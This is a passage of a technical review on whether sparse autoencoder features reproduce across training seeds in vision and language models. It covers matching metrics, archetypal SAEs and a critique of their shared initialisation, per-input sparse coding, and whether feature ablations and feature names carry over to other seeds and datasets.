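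Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both striped features with "stripes", giving an average of (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.95)/3 = 0.90. One-to-one assignment has to pair "striped wing" with "sky", which lowers the average to 0.68. Nearest-neighbour matching also gives 0.68 if it starts from the second SAE, because "sky" has no good match in the first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore averages the scores from both matching directions.

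In large dictionaries the two methods usually agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared them on SAEs for a language model and found that they matched almost the same set of features (an intersection over union of 0.978).

As with F1, an average cosine of 0.5 could mean that half the features return exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every feature returns only approximately. Features without a counterpart still score above zero, because among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.12. Many researchers therefore also report the share of features with a cosine above 0.7.

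### The same direction with different firings

Two features can have the same direction and fire on different images, as Chanin's shuffled decoders showed. Suppressing them would then change different photographs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and firing in one formula. It compares what two matched features add to the activations, and divides the squared difference by the squared size of the first feature's contribution:

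$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' values across all patches, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's values relative to the first's. If the directions nearly coincide ($c$ = 0.95) and the sizes are equal, but the values agree only moderately ($\rho$ = 0.6), the error is 0.86. A feature that never fired would have an error of 1, so the second feature is almost useless as a replacement for the first despite their similar directions. Raising $\rho$ to 0.95 reduces the error to about 0.20.

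*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) paired features from two image SAEs with different seeds when their activations had a correlation of at least 0.6, then compared their directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.83, so features with similar activations tend to point in similar directions. This average excludes features that had no such partner.

### Shared and orphan features in language models

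The best-known measurement comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features once by encoder row and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

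Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs fell as dictionaries grew and as more features fired per input, and it rose with longer training.

Features without a partner, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, although its cosine similarity to the feature assigned to it in the other SAE was only 0.10.

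Feature stability seems to depend heavily on how many features are active per input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Results on SAE types conflict. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Another group found TopK SAEs more consistent. The results may differ because the studies treated dead features differently.

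### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem in vision models. They trained SAEs on ImageNet activations four times with different seeds, matched the features one-to-one between runs, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored around 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpret this as half the features returning and half being new, though the average alone can't establish that.

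Their remedy restricts where a feature's direction can lie. An ordinary SAE can place directions anywhere in activation space. In an archetypal SAE, each direction has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are 32,000 cluster centres that k-means finds in the activations. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a mixture of centres. The strict version has no $\Lambda$. The relaxed version includes it as a small correction of limited size, because mixtures of the centres alone reconstruct the activations less well. This table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2:

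| Method | $R^2$ | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE appears to combine the stability of the older method with the reconstruction quality of a modern SAE.

### Runs that start in the same place

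Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the stability comes from how the features are initialised. In the public code, every run uses the same cluster centres, and $W$ starts by assigning one centre to each feature. Two runs with different seeds therefore start with identical feature directions. If the directions still match after training, it may be because they haven't moved far.

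Brzozowski and Chung tested the effects of the constraint and the starting point separately, using Fel and colleagues' example notebook, which trains on DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits. Distance here is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means more stable features.

| Condition | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
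| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 |
| TopK SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The last two rows are equal because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary TopK SAE with the same initialization. Sharing the initialization across runs raises their agreement by more than the full archetypal method does, because adding the constraint lowers agreement.

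Brzozowski and Chung also tracked the distance during training, on the language model Pythia-160M. Two TopK SAEs with random starts moved steadily closer, to a distance of 0.17. The distance between two archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed near zero throughout. When they randomised the archetypal SAEs' weights but kept the same cluster centres, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so these runs also converged, but more slowly than the TopK SAEs.

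A second objection is that cosine similarity can be high simply because the activations lie far from zero, which makes all the cluster centres point roughly the same way. The average cosine between two different DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove the problem, but the public notebook and software library don't do so. This is a reason to recheck the published figures, though the notebook may differ from the code used for the paper's experiments.

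The argument about the starting point is convincing because the TopK SAE with the shared start is a direct comparison. Its vision evidence is narrow, however, with one class of images, one set of training settings and no tracking of distance during training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also proposes a competing remedy, which ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder direction, and reports better agreement between seeds on language models. Fel and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

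A laboratory that publishes the cluster centres from which it started training makes its dictionary easier for others to reproduce. But agreement between runs that start from the same centres is no evidence that the features belong to the vision model, because two runs sharing a different set of centres might agree on different features.

### Collages of gems

Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known objects, a test that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made twelve sets of 2,000 images. Each image was a collage of four objects from a fixed list, such as different gems. They trained each SAE on a vision model's summary vectors and gave it as many features as there were objects on the list. For each object, they chose the feature and threshold that best predicted its presence, and measured the accuracy of that prediction.

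On DINOv2, the archetypal SAEs averaged about 0.95 and the TopK SAE 0.81. The lists had 9 to 20 objects. If an image contains four of the objects on a list of 20, a feature that never fires is right 80% of the time. With a list of 9, it is right 56% of the time. The TopK score is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the gap between the methods is more meaningful than either score.

The test is also easier than finding attributes in photographs. The researchers knew the correct dictionary size and made the combinations of objects themselves, whereas in photographs striped bellies appear with particular species and habitats. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the archetypal constraint has benefits other than stability. Repeating the collage test with a TopK SAE that starts from the same cluster centres would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

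### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a language model, and estimated how often each feature reappears. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of features that rarely returned fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

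The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset the difference in firing rates.

However, these features had some structure as a group. Their directions occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the space they occupied was similar from run to run. One explanation is that the SAE finds the right region of activation space but divides it differently each time. Suppose a vision model represents the direction a bird is facing as a point on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is then 60° from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none passes the 0.7 threshold even though both SAEs describe the same circle.

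Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They created 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but it may not explain all of those in GPT-2.

When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds, although many still had descriptions that scored well. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a failure that the automated descriptions did not.

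*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports similar evidence for vision, from five SAEs with 4,096 features each, trained on SigLIP 2. The features that account for most of the activation matched almost perfectly across seeds, but this consistency disappeared when the comparison gave all features equal weight. A single run may also be enough to predict which features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a classifier using six statistics from one SAE ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time.

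### Solving for each code separately

An ordinary SAE computes its sparse code in one step, with the same encoder for every input. *Beyond SAEs* proposes replacing the encoder with a small optimisation problem, solved for each activation vector, that finds the sparse code that best reconstructs it. The method then recalculates the active features' values without the sparsity penalty, to correct the shrinkage the penalty causes. It also discourages features that are active together from having similar directions.

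The researchers compared it with six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, using three seeds per setting. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and coefficient consistency is the average correlation between the values of matched features.

| | Dictionary consistency | Coefficient consistency |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.84 | 0.78 |
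| Gain over the average SAE | 17.6% | 35.9% |
| Gain over the best SAE on that measure | 1.9% | 13.3% |

The percentages are relative, so the average SAE scored about 0.71 and 0.57. Compared with the best alternative, the improvement is very small for directions and larger for firing patterns. No single SAE type did well on both. Matching pursuit SAEs, for instance, had similar directions across seeds but much less similar values.

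Higher consistency can be misleading. On CLIP, removing the new method's penalty on similar directions raised dictionary consistency from 0.78 to 0.85, but 45% of the features were then dead or near-duplicates of others. Higher consistency also didn't make features match labels better overall. Using the best five features for each class, the new method scored 0.50 on DINOv2 across six labelled image datasets, while the ordinary SAEs scored between 0.47 and 0.54.

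On artificial data, where the true features are known, methods with more consistent directions also recovered more of those features (a correlation of 0.90). This supports using consistency as a clue when the true features are unknown. The method takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and nobody has tested it on models with billions of parameters.

### Carrying an edit to another seed

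Li tested whether suppressing a feature has the same effect as suppressing its match in another SAE. He trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them one-to-one with features in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, he suppressed one feature and then, separately, the other, and compared the changes in all the vectors that the vision model outputs. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

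| Setting | Features active per patch | Pairs with similar directions and encoder rows | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

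No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features, so a pass is strong evidence that a feature has a real counterpart in the other SAE.

In these three settings, every pair that passed had similar weights, with a cosine above 0.7 between its directions and between its encoder rows. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition failed. The formula that combines direction and firing predicted the wrong outcome for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in a setting, compared with up to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines.

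The settings differ in layer, model and dictionary size, so the table can't show why the pass rates vary. The rates rise as fewer features fire per patch, in line with the results from language models. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 photographs, and larger training sets might give higher rates.

He also checked whether several features of the second SAE could together replace one feature of the first. For pairs with weak matches, even a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features rarely worked. This is compatible with the circle example, where two SAEs cover the same region but their features switch on at different points, because a fixed weighted sum can't always reproduce one firing pattern from the others.

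### From one image collection to another

A feature that returns with every seed may still have a name that doesn't hold on new kinds of images. Repeating the training only tests whether the feature depends on the random start, so checking the name requires running the same fixed feature on another collection. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain why success on one collection doesn't guarantee success on another. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and the test images fill only part of that side. A "striped belly" feature with no false positives in a test on bird images could still fire on striped deckchairs.

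Most available transfer tests evaluate whole dictionaries. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses SAE features to choose training images for classifiers. An SAE trained on ImageNet did this about as well as SAEs trained on the target collections, NABirds and Waterbirds. Olson and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features from ImageNet photographs and tested them on new photographs, pencil sketches and artworks of the same classes. Each classifier combines many features, so it can succeed even if some of them change meaning.

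In a small check of individual features, Li named a feature after a COCO object category if outlines of that object covered at least half of its activation. He then repeated the measurement on new images, also from COCO. The second time, 7 of 18 names failed in the SigLIP setting and 15 of 65 failed in layer 11 of DINOv2. More than nine in ten of the sampled features had no name that passed both measurements, so he could not test whether matched features keep their meaning across seeds.

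No study seems to have chosen a vision feature for an attribute on one dataset, fixed its threshold, and then measured its precision and recall on a second dataset. Such a test would have to account for how common the attribute is. The precision of the "striped belly" feature from the first section would fall from 75% to 37% if 1% of the birds were striped instead of 5%, even with the same error rates. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore better than precision alone for comparing datasets.

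Smaller changes to the input can also switch a feature off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased sentences and checked whether features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 kept firing. Rare features kept firing 65% of the time with 32 active features per input, but 50% of the time with 128, because many were so close to the cutoff that a slight change let another feature replace them. Slightly different photographs of the same bird could have a similar effect, but the study tested only text.

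### Stable errors and unstable truths

A feature can return with every seed and still have the wrong name, because every run learns from the same images. For example, the earlier feature for the head of species A could return in a hundred runs and match "striped belly" equally well each time without responding to stripes.

Conversely, a feature that appears in only one run may represent a real property. When a model represents more properties than the SAE has features, different runs can learn different ones. The Supreme Court feature may be an example. Feature splitting can also differ between runs, so one SAE may have a single "striped" feature where another has several.

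Labels can help distinguish these cases. A researcher can repeat the whole search for "striped belly" in each SAE and score every matched set on the same new photographs. If F1 stays high while the directions change, the result holds for the attribute but not for any particular feature.
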